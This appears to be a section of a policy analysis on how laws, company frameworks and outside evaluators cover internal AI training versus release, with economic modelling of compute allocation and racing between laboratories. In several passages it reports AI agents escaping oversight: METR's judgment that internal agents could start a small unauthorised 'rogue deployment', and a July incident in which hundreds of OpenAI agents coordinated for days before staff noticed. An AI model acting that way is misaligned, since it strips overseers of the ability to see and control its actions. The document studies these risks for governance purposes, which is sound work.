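Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model "on the market", and its definition of such models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before then. On a simple reading, these rules do not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

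Pistillo gives two arguments for reading the Act more widely. First, the European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one placed on the market. Second, and more persuasively in his view, companies usually build an internal model into a larger system with tools and permissions, and putting that system into service, even just for staff, may count as placing the model on the market. The Act also has exceptions for scientific research and for development work before a product enters service. A company using a model to build its successor might rely on these, although that use especially worries researchers. Training itself appears to fall outside the Act.

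The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, is clearer about internal use. Signatories must describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal use companies should disclose. They suggest reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a period in the example is three months, rivals who saw these scores would detect secret racing within about one period, soon enough for pacing to continue.

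OpenAI interprets its legal duties narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to document compliance with SB 53 and the European code, applies the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk to models it has deployed externally. It applies them to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says in the announcement that its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

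### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has long distinguished training from release. Its original version set one danger threshold for deploying a model and another for training it further, which thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A company with only a deployment threshold could keep making a model more capable even if it was already too dangerous to release.

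The distinction mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. The company applied its strictest security to Astra's training and evaluation as well as its use, and many of those jobs had to wait until staff moved them to better-protected computers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework.

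On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should be required to produce a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to argue that its technical safeguards and operating practices are adequate, and that it has properly investigated earlier misbehaviour.

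This moves the main decision from release to a point before the model is finished. It would have applied to the May run in which OpenAI's agents built their message board, which a review before release could not have caught. It does not cover pre-training, when the weights may already be worth stealing. OpenAI also calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aeroplane.

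By November OpenAI had added the idea to its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. Its own staff carry out the reviews. An internal advisory group may examine their decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to report whether a model passed.

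| Rule | Status | Earliest stage at which it binds | What the company must do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Internal use | Send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | Law | Internal use | Plan for the risks and report on them |
| EU AI Act | Law | Release, and perhaps internal use | Meet the duties for models on the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Internal use | Plan for the risks and describe how it uses the model |
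| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's policy | Training, for the most dangerous models | Apply stricter security or wait |
| Safety cases | OpenAI's proposal, partly in use | Reinforcement learning | Justify continuing the run |

The strictest of these rules on training are therefore the ones that a company wrote for itself and can change. They slow OpenAI in the training race but not a rival that has no such rules. The laws apply equally to competitors, but they mostly require documents and let a company train whatever it wants.

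OpenAI seems to recognise this problem. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by the company's leaders, reports that they want all laboratories to show that their safeguards work before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

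### Outsiders who look before the release

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to assess companies' internal AI models, whether or not the companies planned to release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and a good deal of private information about how they used and monitored AI. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

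METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it robust against serious attempts to find and stop it. METR expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. An incident in July fits that warning: hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated for days before staff understood what was happening, although the company did shut them down.

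The assessment covered whole companies and did not depend on a launch date. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called this much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than the usual practice of assessing a single model at its public release. METR is judging its own method, but a review tied to a launch would not have examined OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company did not intend to release.

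The companies kept a lot of control. Each could redact details, and could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

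The report has two weaknesses as a way for rivals to verify pacing. First, it came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview six weeks before the report came out, so competitors learned of the model from Anthropic first. Second, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities. That makes sense if it wants them to take part again, but a rival needs that kind of information to check whether another company has sped up.

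When reports are far apart, a firm has time to cheat between them. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it finished that assessment in mid-December and again took nine weeks to publish, readers would not learn that a firm had begun racing in mid-March until about eleven months after it started. That is well beyond the example's seven-month limit for three-month periods.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company for an extended time, could notice much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest such evaluators, citing METR as an example, and argue that a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. There is some evidence that inside access helps with security. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

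To support pacing, though, an evaluator has to measure how fast a company is advancing and be free to tell its competitors. The work Apollo Research agreed to do at OpenAI in November concerns whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards. That could reveal a dangerous hidden model, but a company can race with models that behave well. An evaluator checking the pace could report only whether the company had passed an agreed level, which would give away few trade secrets.

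The laboratories would first need to agree on how to measure that level. According to the summary of its December proposal, OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, and wants to use it alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is a reasonable measure of progress in pre-training but is less useful for reinforcement learning, so a company could speed up its reinforcement learning without much change in its models' perplexity.

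## How release and training compete for compute and feed each other

A laboratory uses the same chips to train its models and serve its customers, and it increasingly pays for those chips with revenue from customers. Over a few weeks, training and release compete, because a chip being used to serve customers can't train the next model. Over a year or more, revenue from released models pays for training. A precaution that delays a release can therefore slow later training too, while a pause in training can free chips for customers.

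### What Anthropic's accounts show

The most detailed public figures come from the registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes its description of the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes a similar phrase, "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

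Gan calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. The dollar figures that Tom's Hardware took from the filing give the same result:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
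| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Everything else, at least | $1.31 billion | $6.57 billion |
| Share outside paying customers, at least | 56% | 73% |

"Everything else" includes training, research, the company's own use of Claude, and free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users account for at most $640 million, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. OpenAI's split has moved the other way, with research and development falling from about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan cites.

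Anthropic told investors in a filing that customers want more computing power than it has, so it could have rented out any chips it uses for training. If it postpones pre-training, it can use those chips to serve more customers and recover part of the cost of the delay. How much it recovers depends on the hardware, and according to Gan, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

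### How customers pay for the next model

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had almost no revenue left after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so investors were paying for its training. A year later, it had 66 percent of its revenue left after those costs, or about $10.8 billion, which was more than the $6.6 billion it spent on computing for everything except paying customers. Other costs still led to an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, but Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter.

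Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue on average. If it took chips from customers to train a model sooner, it could lose revenue that would have bought several times as many chips. But those chips would arrive late, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A laboratory that expects the training race to end within a year might therefore move chips from customers to training now.

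Anthropic has also committed to buying far more computing power than its current sales can pay for. Tom's Hardware puts the total value of these contracts at roughly $800 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which uses later figures, puts it at $900.9 billion. The five largest contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. The company has $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, enough to cover those five contracts for about 15 months.

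Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity, but its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies this mismatch as a threat to the company's profits. A laboratory with bills of about $2 billion a week can postpone one release and rely on income from its older models, but it can't stay out of the release race for years. Anthropic could afford to stay out for several months in 2022, when its model was much smaller.

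Releasing a model brings in data as well as money. ChatGPT's users, for example, supplied data for GPT-4. Rivals can also collect data from a released model. Mint reports that Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms of service, and that these customers probably include laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. A laboratory that is ahead in the training race may therefore lose some of its lead by releasing its model.

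### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same model of AI development in the paper on allocating compute and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability $F$ rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

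At full speed, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into research that makes models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total compute, $K$, doubles every six months. If $x$ is the share for capability research, capability grows at the rate

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\sqrt{xK},$$

where $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period as AI models help to build their successors. Because of the square root, a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. If it halves its research share, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, partly because it reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

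The danger in the model is a permanent loss of control over AI. It has a state part, $h(F)$, for each month at a given capability, and a step part, $k(F)$, for each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge $S$, which reduces both. Over the whole period, the cumulative hazard $H$ and the chance of catastrophe $P$ are

$$H=\int_0^1\left[\frac{h(F)}{\dot F}+k(F)\right]e^{-S(F)}\,dF,\qquad P=1-e^{-H}.$$

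Slower research makes $\dot F$ smaller, so the laboratory spends longer at each level and the state part grows. The slowdown alone does not change the step part, because the laboratory still makes the same gains. But safety researchers also have more time before the laboratory reaches each level, so $S$ is larger, which shrinks both parts. A year of safety work at the 5 percent share multiplies every later hazard by 0.36.

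Suppose that the state and step parts at some level each contribute one unit of hazard. If the laboratory passes through that level at half speed, the state part doubles and the total rises from two units to three. If it also arrives there a year later, what safety researchers learn in that year reduces the total to 1.07, just over half the original hazard. If it arrives only three months later, the total is 2.32, which is more than the original two. A delay of just under five months would leave the hazard unchanged. If safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, slower research would only increase the hazard.

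### Three laboratories racing, or one rule for all

In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three identical laboratories compete for a commercial prize. A laboratory is more likely to win if it arrives earlier, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, chosen to maximise their joint value.

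| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The paper also gives a figure of 4.1 percent for the common rule when every laboratory uses 25 percent of its compute for safety research, compared with 5.8 percent when each uses the usual 5 percent.

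The race is so much faster because a laboratory that waits alone worsens its own odds of winning. At the racing pace, one more month of delay lowers its expected value by 2.75 percent, nearly all of it through those worse odds. The same month lowers the hazard everyone faces by 2.75 percentage points, so the laboratory has no reason to slow down further. If all three laboratories waited a month, their odds would stay the same, each would lose only 0.25 percent of its value, and the hazard would fall by about 8.3 points.

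Identical laboratories choose the same pace and the same safety share, so this effect comes from incentives, not selection. A short lead also changes the chance of winning the prize only slightly. With the paper's numbers, a laboratory that arrives six weeks after two tied rivals still wins 31 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If one laboratory alone cuts research to 0.06 percent of its compute, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the improvement comes directly from the restrained laboratory's own models, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if its rivals had not slowed at all. Milder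 restraint by one laboratory does little better relative to the same limit on everyone. Cutting research to 10 percent of compute reduces the risk to 68 percent if one laboratory does it and to 52 percent if they all do.

More safety research doesn't end the race either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan tests the effect of extra safety effort by raising every racing laboratory's safety share to 25 percent. The risk falls only to 53.6 percent, because the laboratories move all their remaining compute into capability research.

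That leaves nothing for customers, which shows the model's main weakness as an account of the two races. The model omits sales during the takeoff period from a laboratory's payoff, so racing laboratories will stop selling altogether if the reward for speed is large enough, whereas real laboratories need the money. Including sales could slow the race by giving laboratories a reason to keep chips for customers, or speed it up by letting them buy more chips.

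In the model, if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that in practice laboratories publish late, keep some research private, and help foreign rivals when they publish. The model also leaves out misuse, the usual objection to publishing.

### Where the numbers come from

The inputs are judgments about a scenario. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the 18 months, and a judgment that strict safety regulation would reduce the chance to 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. The division of compute into 50, 5 and 45 percent and the even division of the danger between state risk and step risk are assumptions. Both papers are working papers from November 2026, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help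 derive the algebra and write the simulation code.

Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, then sets the advantage of arriving early at whatever value makes them choose this, so the 18 months is not a prediction. The model does derive the 69 months under the common rule, but this result requires laboratories to almost stop capability research. About 95 percent of the compute would go to running models for customers, and those models would hardly improve for years.

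Changing the share of state risk changes the main result only a little. Under the common rule, the chance of catastrophe is 4.6 percent if state risk makes up a quarter of the danger at full speed, 5.8 percent if it makes up half, and 7.0 percent if it makes up three quarters. If the share is above about 79 percent, laboratories don't choose the assumed racing pace, whatever the early-arrival advantage.

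This stability arises partly because each time Gan changes the share of state risk, he also adjusts how productive safety research is, so that a 12-month pause still reduces the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. A sceptic who thinks that delay mostly prolongs the danger would reject that figure. If all the danger were a state risk that didn't rise with capability, going slowly would always make things worse.

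The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. The laboratories would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even if arriving first earned them nothing extra. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The surveys do not cover this exact scenario, but people who put the risk that low have little reason to accept the model's explanation of why laboratories race.

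### Whether customers or research should give up chips for safety

In the paper on allocating compute, Gan asks whether a laboratory that wants to do more safety research should take the chips from customers or from capability research. If it takes them from customers, it provides less service and loses sales, but it still reaches every level of capability on the original date and so loses no time in the training race.

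Moving compute from customer services to safety research can still do a lot of good. If a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have had during the takeoff, safety research could rise from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the chance falls to about 51 percent, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. The improvement is much smaller than under a 69-month takeoff, but it doesn't require a laboratory to fall behind its rivals in training.

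However, the paper takes the growth of compute as given, though sales pay for some of it. In the simplest version of the policy, customers' share of compute falls from 45 percent to 35 percent, a cut of more than a fifth. At a company with Anthropic's finances, a similar loss of revenue would mean fewer chips a year or two later, which would slow training.

Slowing down is less of a sacrifice for a laboratory that already devotes most of its compute to research, because it loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. Gan finds that above a research share of 64 percent, taking chips from capability research is the less burdensome way to reduce the danger, even if customers could use every chip that research frees at the end of the takeoff period. Anthropic's 73 percent is above that line, but it includes free users and internal use. Without free users, the minimum is 66 percent.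 Gan reports that safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. Subtracting that proportion leaves about 62 percent, which still includes internal use, so Anthropic could be on either side of the line.

### If a leader stops selling its best model

So far, the need for money has tied the two races together. Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that a leading laboratory might eventually separate them by releasing less and keeping its best models for its own research. A company whose models can do AI research might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and its sales could look small by comparison. If the first company to reach AGI also takes most of the market, selling a nearly finished AGI would only help competitors catch up. A laboratory might also say less about its progress to avoid provoking them.

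The training race would then continue with little or no release race. Customers, outside testers and rivals would see only older models, and rules that apply at release would seldom cover the strongest ones. A laboratory could complete every test that normally precedes a release without losing sales, but it would have less commercial reason to.

There is little evidence that a laboratory has withheld a model to protect a lead. Stix and colleagues point to OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates voices. OpenAI finished it in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024, but Stix and colleagues describe the delay as caution. Anthropic likewise gave safety as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The clearest case is Safe Superintelligence, which said in 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. It must rely on investors until it builds one.

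Freeing the chips that serve customers would not be much of a reason to stop selling. If Anthropic moved all its computing from paying customers to research, the research share could rise from 73 percent to 100 at most. Research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of computing, so research would go 17 percent faster, and the company would give up all its revenue. In the model's baseline, moving the 45 percent of computing that serves customers into capability research shortens the takeoff from 18 months to 14.6. A laboratory might accept that trade if it thought the race was nearly over, but not if it still had years of bills to pay.

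Denying rivals the use of a model is a better reason to withhold it, and a laboratory could do so without leaving the market. It could sell last year's model, or a version that refuses to do AI research, while its own staff used the best one. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so it could not withhold improvements for long without losing sales. Google could withhold them for longer because it has other large businesses to pay for its training.

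### Whether AI research has begun to speed itself up

The case for keeping a model private depends on how much it speeds up research. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint, and in the third quarter the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Stix and colleagues quote Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic's September figure came at least a year after that deadline.

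The figures show that Claude does much of Anthropic's programming, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. In April, Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview was doubling the pace of progress. Amodei later described a drastic speed-up, but his account does not separate AI's help from the effect of more chips.

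That effect could be large. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. If this increase gave Anthropic about five times as much computing power, its research could have become 2.2 times as fast under Gan's model, even without any help from AI.

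For acceleration to be self-sustaining, each model would have to speed up work on the next one enough that progress kept accelerating even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Neither the code figures nor Amodei's account establishes this, and Anthropic's filing describes it as a goal. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

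If such an acceleration began, a small lead in the training race could become a large one. In Gan's model, a laboratory running at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff and only three more to finish. The median lead on Epoch AI's index is seven weeks, and a rival that far behind would be only about 65 percent of the way through when the leader finished. Three quarters of the danger in the model falls in the second half of the takeoff, so a precaution that takes a few weeks would put a laboratory furthest behind when care matters most.
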